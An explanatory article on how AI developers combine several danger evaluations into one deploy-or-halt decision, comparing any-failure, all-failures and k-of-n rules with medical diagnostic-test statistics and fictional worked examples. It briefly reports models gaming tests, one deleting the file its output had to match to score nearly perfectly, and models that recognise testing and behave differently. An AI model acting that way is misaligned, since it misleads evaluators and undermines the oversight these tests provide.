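# Combining Danger Evaluations of AI Models: Halting on Any Failure or on Several

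## What a danger evaluation can get right and wrong

Before an AI developer releases a new model, it usually tests whether the model could help someone do serious harm. A danger evaluation is a set of questions or tasks that gives evidence about one such danger, such as the model's ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. Developers tend to run several evaluations for the same danger. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, 2025) call a collection of tests that serves one risk decision an evaluation suite.

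However many tests a developer runs, it makes a single decision, to deploy the model or to halt. Halting may mean dropping the release, delaying it or adding safeguards first. A missed danger is a decision to deploy a model that has the dangerous ability, and a false halt is a decision to hold back a model that lacks it. People fear missed dangers, but false halts do harm too. Gekker and colleagues point out that needlessly strict evaluations keep useful models from people and reduce trust in the tests, which is a problem when a real risk turns up.

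Doctors have dealt with this problem for much longer, since they have to decide whether to treat a patient when some tests for a disease come back positive and others negative. Medical statistics therefore already has terms for test errors, and most of them apply to AI evaluations unchanged.

### From a danger to a yes-or-no result

A suite starts from a description of what would count as dangerous. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines a capability threshold as the level of ability at which access to a model would significantly increase someone's power to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles such risks, gives a typical example. A model reaches its "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful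 help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the framework is due to change, but thresholds are common in the field. The danger condition holds when a model has crossed the threshold.

Most thresholds of this kind are stated in words, without numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' policies, found that the AI company Anthropic had defined only one of its thresholds quantitatively, the one on the speed-up of AI research. The review found no explanation of how the company would measure it.

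Developers cannot directly test whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with an AI model's help, because letting someone try would be unethical. They instead use proxies, tasks where they expect performance to correlate with the dangerous ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists the main forms: multiple-choice exams, open-ended questions graded by a person, practical tasks that the model attempts with software tools, and trials that measure how well people do a difficult task with the model's help.

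Each of these yields a score, but the decision is yes or no, so the developer picks a cut-off. A score at or above it counts as positive, and a score below it counts as negative. OpenAI sets the cut-offs for its automated tests in advance and calls them "indicative thresholds." In a worked example by Gekker and colleagues about attacks on infrastructure, a model reaches the cut-off if its code spreads through a network and causes damage in 10 percent of attempts.

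A positive result indicates danger, as a positive medical test indicates disease. When people say that a model "failed" a safety evaluation, they mean that the result was positive. "Failed" can be confusing, because in a test of dangerous ability the model fails the evaluation by succeeding at the task.

Newman and Kohn (2018), in *Multiple tests and multivariable decision rules*, a chapter of a medical textbook, note that turning a measurement into a yes or no discards information. If the cut-off on an exam is 60 percent, for example, models that score 61 and 99 get the same result, and a model that scores 59 gets the opposite one. Where the cut-off is set also determines which errors the test makes. A low cut-off flags more of the dangerous models, but also more of the models that aren't dangerous. Some developers deliberately set it low so that a model tests positive while it is still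 some distance from the threshold, which leaves time to prepare safeguards.

The scores may offer no obvious place to set a cut-off. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) tested 11 models for risky behaviour and moved the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.5 in small steps. For every model, the share of cases flagged fell almost in a straight line, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. The choice of cut-off therefore matters little for comparing models but a great deal for deciding about a single model. The paper recommends setting it according to the consequences of false positives and false negatives in the case at hand.

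### Counting the errors

To count a test's errors, someone needs an independent way of finding out the truth, which statisticians call a reference standard. Medicine often has one. *Binary diagnostic tests*, a chapter of a biostatistics textbook, uses figures from the Million Women Study, in which 122,355 women aged 50 to 64 had a mammogram. Researchers followed them for a year to see who had breast cancer, with tissue examination as the reference standard. *Binary diagnostic tests* gives these counts:

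| | Breast cancer | No breast cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive mammogram | 629 | 3,885 | 4,514 |
| Negative mammogram | 97 | 117,744 | 117,841 |
| Total | 726 | 121,629 | 122,355 |

Sensitivity is the probability that a test is positive when the condition is present, here 629 out of 726, or 86.6 percent. Specificity is the probability that a test is negative when the condition is absent, here 117,744 out of 121,629, or 96.8 percent. The base rate is the probability of the condition before any testing, in this group 726 out of 122,355, or about 0.6 percent.

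For AI dangers a reference standard is mostly missing, so real error rates are hard to come by. A fictional case has to do. Suppose that a developer has five tests for one danger, each with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and that 10 percent of models of this kind have the danger condition. All these figures are invented. If the developer ran one of the tests on 1,000 such models, it could expect these results:

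| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Negative result | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity and specificity come from reading down the columns. A developer who has a result and wants to know whether the model is dangerous needs to read along the rows. The positive predictive value, which is the probability that the condition holds given a positive result, is 80 out of 170, or 47 percent. The negative predictive value, which is the probability that the condition is absent given a negative result, is 810 out of 830, or 97.6 percent, so a model that tests negative still has a 2.4 percent chance of being dangerous.

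Many people find the 47 percent surprising. The test is right about most models of either kind, and yet a positive result is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The reason is that models without the danger outnumber dangerous ones nine to one, so a 10 percent error rate among the 900 produces more positives than an 80 percent success rate among the 100. As a formula, which is a case of Bayes' theorem:

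positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

With the figures above, this is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09) = 0.47. Predictive values therefore change with the base rate even when the test stays the same. In the mammography data, only 14 percent of the women with a positive result had cancer. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a base rate of 4.5 percent, 56 percent of the women with a positive result would have cancer.

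The likelihood ratio separates what a result contributes from what the developer believed beforehand. It is the number of times more probable a result is if the danger condition holds than if it does not. The counts are easiest to compare per 100 models of each kind:

| | Per 100 dangerous models | Per 100 models without the danger | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 80 | 10 | 8 |
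| Negative result | 20 | 90 | 0.22 |

Multiplying the ratio by the odds before the test gives the odds after it. A base rate of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9. A positive result changes them to 8 to 9, or 8 chances in 17, which is 47 percent again. A negative result changes them to 2 to 81, or 2.4 percent. *Binary diagnostic tests* repeats a common medical rule of thumb that a ratio above 10 is strong evidence for ruling a condition in and a ratio below 0.1 is strong evidence for ruling it out. Neither result in the fictional case is that strong.

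With two or more tests it is tempting to go on multiplying. That works only under conditional independence: once it is fixed whether the danger condition holds, one test's result says nothing about another's. Two of the fictional tests, A and B, would then divide the 1,000 models like this:

| Test A | Test B | Dangerous | Not dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 64 | 9 |
| Positive | Negative | 16 | 81 |
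| Negative | Positive | 16 | 81 |
| Negative | Negative | 4 | 729 |

Of the 80 dangerous models that are positive on A, 64 are positive on B, as are 16 of the 20 that are negative on A. Both rates are 80 percent, so among dangerous models, test A's result makes no difference to test B's. Across all 1,000 models, the two results are correlated because both tests respond to the same danger. Of the models positive on A, 43 percent are positive on B, compared with only 12 percent of those negative on A. Two positives now have a likelihood ratio of 8 × 8 = 64, which raises the probability of danger to 88 percent.

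Real tests often break this condition. Newman and Kohn think that departures from independence "are probably the rule rather than the exception" in medicine. Their example is two ultrasound signs of Down syndrome, extra fluid at the back of the neck and an absent nasal bone, in 5,556 fetuses. The likelihood ratios are about 7 and 28, and multiplying them gives 194, but the actual ratio when both signs were present was 69. Among fetuses without the syndrome, 7.5 percent of those with the neck sign also lacked a visible nasal bone, compared with 2.0 percent of the rest, probably because some normal fetuses develop slowly and show both signs. With a base rate of 6 percent, the probability of Down syndrome when both signs were present was 81 percent, while multiplying the ratios would give 92.5 percent.

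### Why one test is rarely enough

In the fictional case, a model with a single positive result has close to an even chance of being dangerous. The risk is much lower after a single negative result, but 20 of the 830 models that test negative are still dangerous, or about one in 40. That is a high rate for the harms OpenAI's framework concerns, which are on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

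Proxies add their own errors, which can overstate or understate a model's ability. Gekker and colleagues describe a hacking exercise in which a model had to extract hidden text from a file. The model produced the right text without ever opening the file, evidently because the exercise was in its training data. In another test, a model earned a nearly perfect score by deleting the file that its output had to match. Both scores overstated ability. Other designs understate it. In a test without internet access, the model lacks something that real attackers have, and all-or-nothing scoring gives zero to a model that completes nine tenths of the task. Gekker and colleagues propose using several tests of much the same ability, so that one lucky or unlucky result does not determine the decision.

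Evaluations also probably miss dangerous capabilities more often than they report ones a model lacks. OpenAI regards any one-time measurement of a model's capability as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding better ways to draw ability out of existing models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites researchers who improved performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times, partly by giving the model tools and having it reason step by step. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, write that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. They add that some models now recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust.

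Weak testing has much the same effect as a cut-off that is too high. It lowers scores, so fewer dangerous models test positive and sensitivity falls. If sensitivity fell from 0.80 to 0.60 in the fictional case, with specificity unchanged, a negative result would leave a 4.7 percent chance of danger, about twice the earlier figure. The developer would see the same negative result, with no sign that it had become less reliable.

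On August 7, 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This threshold, the company's highest, covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model then scored 100 percent on a test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra had memorised the answers from its training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did well on that test too, and in expert-led trials it broke out of a hardened browser. OpenAI concluded that the model had crossed the threshold.

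Astra was an easy case in one respect, since the published results all agreed, but results will often conflict. If the five fictional tests are conditionally independent, about 44 percent of models will get mixed results, meaning at least one positive and at least one negative. That includes 67 of every 100 dangerous models and 41 of every 100 others, so mixed results are common and do not by themselves show whether a model is dangerous. The developer has to decide whether to halt on any positive result, only if all five are positive, or at some number in between.

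## The two basic rules: halt on any failure, or only if every test fails

A developer who halts whenever at least one evaluation is positive follows a rule that medical statisticians call "believe the positive". A developer who halts only when every evaluation is positive follows the rule they call "believe the negative". The names refer to what someone does when tests disagree: believing the positive result means halting, and believing the negative one means deploying. Plainer names are the any-failure rule and the all-failures rule. With two tests, they lead to these decisions:

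| Test A | Test B | Any-failure rule | All-failures rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Halt | Halt |
| Positive | Negative | Halt | Deploy |
| Negative | Positive | Halt | Deploy |
| Negative | Negative | Deploy | Deploy |

The two rules lead to different decisions only when a model passes some tests and fails others. In the fictional case from the previous section, 194 of 1,000 models would pass one test and fail the other. Of these, 32 are dangerous and 162 are not. Switching from the all-failures rule to the any-failure rule would therefore stop 32 more dangerous models and add 162 false halts, about five for each additional dangerous model stopped.

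Each of the table's four rows can lead to a halt or a deployment, so there are 16 possible rules for combining two tests. Some are absurd, such as halting only when the tests disagree. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025) point out in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* that if each test does better than chance, and rules that ignore the tests are left out, the efficient choices are the any-failure rule, the all-failures rule and relying on a single test. A rule is efficient if no other rule improves sensitivity without losing specificity, or the reverse. With three tests there are 256 possible rules and with four there are 65,536, including compromises such as halting when a majority of tests are positive.

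### Where the names come from

Researchers in medical decision-making have studied both rules, with much of the work dating from the 1980s. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) describe some of this work in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed*. Politser (1982), in *Reliability, Decision Rules, and the Value of Repeated Tests*, calculated how the performance of both rules changes with the correlation between tests. A few years later, Hershey and colleagues compared how much different sequences of tests benefit patients and found that an additional test can make decisions worse. Marshall (1989), in *The Predictive Value of Simple Rules for Combining Two Diagnostic Tests*, called the rules "believe the positive" and "believe the negative" and examined how each affects the predictive values.

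Other authors have used other names for the same two rules:

| Any-failure rule | All-failures rule |
|---|---|
| Believe the positive | Believe the negative |
| OR rule | AND rule |
| Any heuristic, "Any+" | All heuristic, "Both+" |
| Disjunctive positivity criterion | Conjunctive positivity criterion |
| Parallel reading | Serial reading |
| | Unanimity rule, orthogonal testing |

The names "OR" and "AND" come from logic. The any-failure rule halts if test A or test B is positive, and the all-failures rule halts only if both are. The rules are also called "disjunctive" (OR) and "conjunctive" (AND). Fanshawe and colleagues complain that the field "lacks a common vocabulary", which made it hard for them to find the relevant papers.

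### Deriving the error rates

The formulas are short if one starts from the cases in which all the tests have to agree. Write Se for a test's sensitivity and Sp for its specificity. Under the any-failure rule, a dangerous model gets through only if every test misses it. Test A misses a dangerous model with probability 1 − Se(A), and test B does so with probability 1 − Se(B). If the tests are conditionally independent, these probabilities multiply, so both miss with probability (1 − Se(A)) × (1 − Se(B)). A model without the danger gets through only if both tests are negative, which has probability Sp(A) × Sp(B). Hence:

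any-failure sensitivity = 1 − (1 − Se(A)) × (1 − Se(B))

any-failure specificity = Sp(A) × Sp(B)

In the fictional case, each test has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. Of 100 dangerous models, test A flags 80 and test B flags 16 of the remaining 20, so the rule of halting on any failure halts 96, a sensitivity of 0.96. Of 900 models without the danger, test A clears 810 and test B clears 729 of those, so the rule's specificity is 0.81.

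Under the all-failures rule, the developer halts a dangerous model only if both tests flag it, and halts a harmless one only if both tests raise a false alarm:

all-failures sensitivity = Se(A) × Se(B)

all-failures specificity = 1 − (1 − Sp(A)) × (1 − Sp(B))

Of the 100 dangerous models, 64 fail both tests, so the sensitivity is 0.64. Both tests raise a false alarm for only 9 of the 900 other models, so the specificity is 0.99. Exchanging sensitivity and specificity turns one pair of formulas into the other.

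Each further test adds one more factor to each product. With the sign ∏ for "multiply over all the tests", the general formulas for n conditionally independent tests are:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Any-failure rule | 1 − ∏(1 − Se) | ∏Sp |
| All-failures rule | ∏Se | 1 − ∏(1 − Sp) |

Böttcher and colleagues give the formulas in this form, as do Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*. For longer suites of the fictional tests, the results are:

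| Number of tests | Any-failure sensitivity | Any-failure specificity | All-failures sensitivity | All-failures specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.9997 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.99999 |
| 10 | 0.9999999 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.9999999999 |

Each rule makes one kind of error rare and the other common. With five tests, the any-failure rule lets through about 3 of every 10,000 dangerous models but halts 41 percent of harmless ones. The all-failures rule halts only one in 100,000 harmless models but lets through 67 percent of dangerous ones. With ten tests, the any-failure rule halts 65 percent of harmless models, and the all-failures rule lets through 89 percent of dangerous ones.

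Other figures would change how quickly this happens, but not the direction. Under the any-failure rule, adding a test can only turn a deployment into a halt, so sensitivity cannot fall and specificity cannot rise. Under the all-failures rule, an additional test can only turn halts into deployments. Both effects hold even if the tests are not independent.

A developer planning a long suite can use the formulas to work out how accurate each test must be. The any-failure rule suits tests that rarely raise false alarms. To keep the rate of false halts at 10 percent under this rule, each of five tests needs a specificity of about 0.98, and each of ten needs about 0.99. The all-failures rule suits tests that rarely miss a dangerous model. To keep the suite's sensitivity at 0.80 under that rule, each of five tests needs a sensitivity of about 0.96.

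Rapid tests for covid-19 rarely raise false alarms. Böttcher and colleagues list three widely used ones with median sensitivities of 74.8, 68.1 and 68.7 percent in people with symptoms, and specificities of 99.7, 99.0 and 100 percent. They caution that the tests may not be conditionally independent. If they were, the any-failure rule would have a sensitivity of 97.5 percent and a specificity of 98.7 percent, so believing any positive result would add very few false alarms. The all-failures rule would detect only 35 percent of infected people.

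Public-health researchers used both rules during the pandemic in surveys of how many people had been infected. A survey in Vienna required three positive tests to count someone as infected, while one in Santiago, Chile, counted anyone with a single positive out of four. Böttcher and colleagues, who collected these examples, think such protocols are often ad hoc and worse than the best available way of combining the tests.

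Two limits, which *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* takes from a textbook by Pepe, are useful for rough checks. The false-positive rate of the any-failure rule is at most the sum of the two tests' false-positive rates, and the sensitivity of the all-failures rule is at least the sum of their sensitivities minus one. For two of the fictional tests, the limits are 0.20 and 0.60, close to the 0.19 and 0.64 calculated by assuming independence. The limits hold however the tests' errors are related, unlike the formulas, which assume independence.

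### What the rules do to predictive values

The choice of rule also changes how likely it is that a halted model is dangerous and how likely it is that a deployed one is. With a base rate of 10 percent, the fictional tests give:

| Rule | Halted models that are dangerous | Deployed models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 47% | 2.4% |
| Any-failure, 2 tests | 36% | 0.5% |
| Any-failure, 5 tests | 21% | 0.006% |
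| Any-failure, 10 tests | 15% | 0.000003% |
| All-failures, 2 tests | 88% | 3.9% |
| All-failures, 5 tests | 99.97% | 7.0% |
| All-failures, 10 tests | Over 99.99% | 9.0% |

The middle column is the positive predictive value, and the last column is one minus the negative predictive value. Under the any-failure rule, a deployed model is very unlikely to be dangerous, but a halt is weak evidence of danger. With ten tests, a halted model has a 15 percent chance of being dangerous, hardly more than the 10 percent it had before testing. Under the all-failures rule, a halt is almost certainly justified, but a model that passes at least one of ten tests is nearly as likely to be dangerous as an untested model.

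These percentages average over very different sets of results. Under the any-failure rule, the developer halts a model with one positive and four negatives, although its chance of being dangerous is only 0.2 percent if the tests are conditionally independent. Under the all-failures rule, the developer deploys a model with four positives and one negative, although its chance of being dangerous is 99 percent. The probabilities alone justify neither decision. Halting the first model can still make sense if missing a danger would be bad enough, but deploying the second makes no sense under any plausible weighing of a missed danger against an unnecessary halt.

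The any-failure rule usually makes deployments safer, and the all-failures rule usually makes halts more reliable. Marshall's paper asked when this fails. According to Fanshawe and colleagues' summary of the answer, in most realistic cases the any-failure rule raises the negative predictive value and lowers the positive one, and the all-failures rule does the reverse. The exceptions arise when the tests are strongly correlated and the strength of the correlation differs between people with the disease and people without it.

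The fictional case shows why. Suppose the developer starts with test A alone, which halts 170 models, 47 percent of them dangerous. Adding test B under the any-failure rule also halts the 97 models that are negative on A and positive on B. Only 16 percent of these are dangerous, so the share of dangerous models in the halted group falls to 36 percent. Removing them from the deployed group, where only 2.4 percent of models were dangerous, makes that group safer. The usual pattern holds if the share of dangerous models among the additional halted models lies between 2.4 and 47 percent.

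Now suppose that both tests raise false alarms for the same 90 harmless models, perhaps because they share a faulty grader, while their misses remain independent. The second test no longer adds 81 harmless models to the halts under the any-failure rule, but it still adds 16 dangerous ones. That rule then halts 96 dangerous and 90 harmless models, and its positive predictive value rises to 52 percent. The all-failures rule halts 64 dangerous models and the same 90 harmless ones, so its positive predictive value falls to 42 percent, which is lower than with one test.

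For AI developers, shared misses are probably the greater worry. If both tests miss the same 20 dangerous models and only their false alarms are independent, adding test B under the any-failure rule catches no more dangerous models. The stricter rule halts 81 more harmless models, which slightly raises the share of dangerous models among those deployed, from 2.4 to 2.7 percent.

Something close to this happened in data that Fanshawe and colleagues analysed, on patients with symptoms who took a stool test for bowel cancer twice. Ten patients had cancer and 1,299 did not. The first test detected nine of the ten cancers and gave 129 false positives. Counting a positive on either test raised the false positives to 177 but detected no more cancers, because the patient the first test missed also tested negative on the second. Among patients with a positive result, the share with cancer fell from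 6.5 to 4.8 percent. Among the rest, it rose from one in 1,171 to one in 1,123. If the two tests had been independent, the expected sensitivity would have been 0.99. The observed sensitivity was 0.90, though with only ten cancers the difference could easily be due to chance.

A milder exception needs no correlation between the tests. If test B is much better than test A, the any-failure rule can have a higher positive predictive value than A alone, but not higher than B alone, as long as the tests are conditionally independent and better than chance. Böttcher and colleagues show that, for two tests meeting these conditions, the all-failures rule has at least as high a positive predictive value as the any-failure rule, and the any-failure rule has at least as high a negative predictive value, whatever the base rate.

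Real data do not always show the expected gains clearly either. *Spine Fragility Fracture Prediction Using TBS and BMD in Postmenopausal Women* combined two measures of bone condition in a group of women, 8.67 percent of whom had a fracture. Under the any-failure rule, 62 percent of the women tested positive. Sensitivity rose to 90.7 percent and specificity fell to 41 percent. The negative predictive value was 97.9 percent, significantly better than that of either measure alone. The positive predictive value was 12.7 percent, not significantly different from that of either measure alone, because a rule that flags most of a population can hardly raise this value far above the base rate.

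### Parallel, serial and the meaning of "positive"

The words "parallel" and "serial" are one of two ambiguities that make this literature easy to misread. Nusinovici, Madouasse and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of Two PCR Tests for Coxiella burnetii Detection*, looked for the bacterium that causes Q fever on 95 French dairy farms. They tested milk from each farm's tank and dust from its barn, running both tests every time, and then read each pair of results in two ways. In "parallel reading", which is the any-failure rule, a farm is positive if either test is positive. In "serial reading", which is the all-failures rule, it is positive only if both are. Of 380 pairs of results, 264 were positive in parallel reading and 146 in serial reading. In the model that fitted the data best, parallel reading had a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.72, while serial reading had a sensitivity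 of 0.62 and a specificity of 1. The specificity was 1 partly because the researchers assumed that the milk test never gave false positives.

Other authors use "parallel" and "serial" for the order of testing. Fanshawe and colleagues call testing parallel when everyone gets every test, and serial when the result of one test determines whether a person gets the next. Radiopaedia's *Sensitivity and specificity of multiple tests*, a reference page for radiologists, distinguishes the order of testing from the rule for combining results. Doctors can combine results in an "and" or an "or" manner, and with either rule they can perform the tests at the same time or one after another. A developer could, for example, run five evaluations one by one and halt at the first positive, which is serial testing with the any-failure rule.

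The order of the tests doesn't affect accuracy, provided that each test would give the same result whenever the developer ran it. Under the any-failure rule, later results can't change the decision once one test is positive, so a developer can stop there and reach the same decision as if they had run the whole suite. Under the all-failures rule, the same is true after the first negative. Böttcher and Felder note that the order changes only the expected cost of testing and any harm the tests do. A reader who sees evaluations described as "serial" therefore still has to find out which rule the developer applies to the results.

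The other ambiguity is about what counts as positive. In danger evaluations a positive result is bad news, but many people who work on AI talk about models passing safety tests, and in everyday speech passing is the positive outcome. Suppose a company announces that it will release a model only if the model passes every evaluation. The company is following the any-failure rule, or OR rule, because a single failure blocks the release, even though the word "every" makes the policy sound like the AND rule. Böttcher and colleagues also describe the OR rule in terms of negative results when they write that all tests must be negative for a person to count as uninfected.

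The equivalence is one of De Morgan's laws: "not (A or B)" means the same as "(not A) and (not B)". If someone defines "positive" as "safe", the labels swap. Halting on any failure becomes "believe the negative", and the suite's sensitivity becomes its specificity, but the policy and its consequences stay the same. The terms "any-failure" and "all-failures" avoid this problem as long as "failure" always means a sign of danger. A reader can classify an unfamiliar policy by checking whether the developer halts when a model has one bad result and several good ones. If so, the policy follows the any-failure rule.

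### A graded any-failure rule

So far each test has given a yes or no about one threshold. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) extends the any-failure rule to degrees of danger, though not under that name. Its mathematical model places AI systems on a single scale of danger and orders the tests by the level each can detect. A system's estimated danger is the highest level at which any test is positive. If nine tests indicate level 3 and one indicates level 7, the estimate is 7. A developer who halts when the estimate reaches a threshold therefore halts if at least one test at or above that threshold is positive.

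The probability that the suite detects a dangerous system follows from the same reasoning as before. Call the threshold y\*, the system's true level y, and the rate at which the tests detect danger at level u, per unit of the scale, r(u). Cut the stretch from y\* to y into many narrow slices. The tests in one slice detect the danger with a probability of roughly r(u) times the width of the slice, and the system escapes only if the tests in every slice miss it. Multiplying the probabilities of missing, and letting the slices become ever narrower, gives:

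probability of detection = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y\* to y

This is 1 − ∏(1 − Se) for a continuous range of tests. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and the detection rate is 0.5 throughout. A system at level 10 then goes undetected with probability exp(−2.5), or 8 percent. If the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6 because the developer has few tests for severe dangers, the probability rises to exp(−0.5 − 0.4), or 41 percent. Bova and colleagues report similar figures from their illustrations. When they place the threshold in the poorly tested range, the chance of missing the system exceeds 80 percent. A suite with many good tests can therefore still miss a dangerous system if few of them cover the levels that matter for the decision.

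The model leaves out false positives. Bova and colleagues assume that a test for a level above the system's true level is never positive, so the suite can underestimate the danger but never overestimate it. Specificity is therefore 1 however many tests there are, and adding tests can only help. They made the assumption to keep the mathematics manageable and suggest that later work relax it.

The assumption has some basis, because a model rarely succeeds by luck at a long task that is beyond its ability. But false alarms occur, as when the model reproduced the answer to a hacking exercise from its training data. They affect the maximum more than any other statistic, since a single mistaken result at the top of the scale determines the estimate. If ten independent tests measure abilities above a system's true level and each has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, the estimate has a 65 percent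 chance of being too high. Bova and colleagues mention the median as an alternative, which would behave more like a majority rule. They prefer the maximum because evaluators want to notice dangerous abilities as early as possible.

This also affects what we can learn from the model about developers' behaviour. One obstacle to good testing that Bova and colleagues list is "motivated reasoning", in which a developer facing a deadline dismisses early warnings as false positives. If false positives never happen, every such dismissal is a mistake. But with five of the fictional tests under the any-failure rule, 79 percent of halts are false, so a developer who doubts a warning will usually be right. That makes it harder for anyone, including the developer, to recognise when the doubt is only an excuse.

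## Requiring several failures, and suites that test for several dangers

People who think that a single failed evaluation is too little to justify a halt often ask for "several concordant failures". They usually mean that a certain number of tests must fail, whatever the others show. Read literally, the phrase could also mean the all-failures rule, under which one pass in a suite of five tests overrides four failures. The usual meaning can be stated exactly as a k-of-n rule, under which the developer halts if at least k of the n tests fail. With k = 1 this is the any-failure rule and with k = n it is the all-failures rule, so a suite of five tests leaves three rules in between.

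Engineers who combine reports from many sensors use the same rules. The survey *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) calls them counting rules. The best-known is the majority rule, but its name is ambiguous when the number of tests is even. The survey defines a majority of four tests as three, while *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) sets k at half of n, which is two. With the fictional tests from the earlier sections, which have a sensitivity of 0.80, requiring two failures out of four misses 2.7 percent of dangerous models, and requiring three misses 18 percent. A policy should therefore state k and n.

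### What the rules in between achieve

Suppose that all n tests are equally accurate and conditionally independent, and that each is positive with probability p. The probability that exactly j of them are positive is then

C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j tests are positive. Three positives out of five can occur in 10 ways. For a dangerous model p is 0.80, so each way has a probability of 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.02048, and exactly three positives have a probability of 0.2048. The developer halts at k positives or more, so the remaining step is to add up the terms from k to n:

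probability of a halt = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), for j from k to n

If p is the sensitivity of one test, the result is the sensitivity of the rule. If p is one minus the specificity of a test, the result is the rate of false halts, and the rule's specificity is one minus that. For five fictional tests and 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, the formula gives:

| Failures needed | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed dangers | False halts |
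|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.9997 | 0.590 | 0.03 | 369 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.993 | 0.919 | 0.7 | 73 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.942 | 0.991 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.737 | 0.9995 | 26 | 0.4 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.328 | 0.99999 | 67 | 0.01 |
| A single test | 0.80 | 0.90 | 20 | 90 |

The 2-of-5 and 3-of-5 rules each beat a single test on both sensitivity and specificity. The 1-of-5 and 5-of-5 rules can each improve only one of the two measures.

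From one row to the next, each additional failure required avoids fewer false halts and lets through a larger number of dangerous models. Requiring two failures instead of one avoids 295 false halts per 1,000 models and lets through less than one additional dangerous model. Requiring three instead of two avoids another 66 false halts but lets through five additional dangerous models, or about one for every 13 false halts avoided. Requiring four instead of three avoids only seven more false halts and lets through 20 additional dangerous models. How many failures to require depends on the base rate and on how much worse a missed danger is than a false halt.

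Counting failures works because dangerous models fail many more tests than harmless ones. Out of five tests, a dangerous model fails an average of 4 and a harmless one an average of 0.5, so a cut-off can be set between them. The gap widens as tests are added. With ten tests and k = 5, sensitivity is 0.994 and specificity is 0.998, whereas the any-failure rule halts 65 percent of harmless models. Viswanathan and Varshney (1997), in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, a review of research on sensors such as radar and sonar, cite a proof that the OR and AND rules are not the best choices when there are many sensors.

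Requiring several failures works only if the number required, k, rises with the number of tests, n. A policy of halting at two failures, with no fixed suite size, becomes stricter every time someone adds a test. It halts 8 percent of harmless models with five fictional tests, 26 percent with ten and 61 percent with twenty.

Requiring several failures can also perform worse than a single test. A 3-of-5 rule is more sensitive than its individual tests only if each detects more than half of the dangerous models. If weak testing reduced each test's sensitivity to 40 percent, the 3-of-5 rule would detect only 32 percent of dangerous models, while the 2-of-5 rule would still detect 66 percent. The 2-of-5 rule, however, improves specificity only if each test's false-positive rate is below about 13 percent, and the rate for the fictional tests is 10 percent, only slightly below that limit. These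 results assume that the tests are conditionally independent. If the five tests always made the same errors, combining them would be no better than using one test, whatever the value of k.

The number of failures also says how likely the model is to be dangerous:

| Failures out of five | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 | 0.006% |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.70 | 7% |
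| 3 | 25 | 74% |
| 4 | 910 | 99% |
| 5 | 32,768 | 99.97% |

A failure has a likelihood ratio of 8 and a pass one of 0.22, so replacing a pass with a failure multiplies the combined likelihood ratio by 36. In the row for two failures, the model is slightly less likely to be dangerous than an untested one, because the three passes outweigh the two failures. A developer who follows the 2-of-5 rule therefore halts some models that look slightly safer after testing than before. That can be right if the danger is grave enough, but the two failures would be a poor explanation for the decision.

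### Comparing every possible rule

A rule that only counts failures doesn't depend on which tests failed, but many other rules do. Four tests allow 65,536 possible rules. Five tests can produce 32 patterns of results, which allow more than four billion rules. Böttcher and colleagues wrote an algorithm that checks every possible rule for a given suite to find the ones worth using.

The algorithm takes each test's sensitivity and specificity and assumes conditional independence. For every pattern of results, it multiplies the tests' probabilities to find how often the pattern occurs in infected people and how often in uninfected people. For each rule, it then adds up the probabilities of the patterns that the rule counts as positive. The sum for infected people is the rule's sensitivity, and the sum for uninfected people is its false-positive rate. The algorithm plots each rule as a point,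 with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis, and draws the tightest convex outline around all the points. The rules on the upper left edge are the unbeaten ones, which the previous section called efficient.

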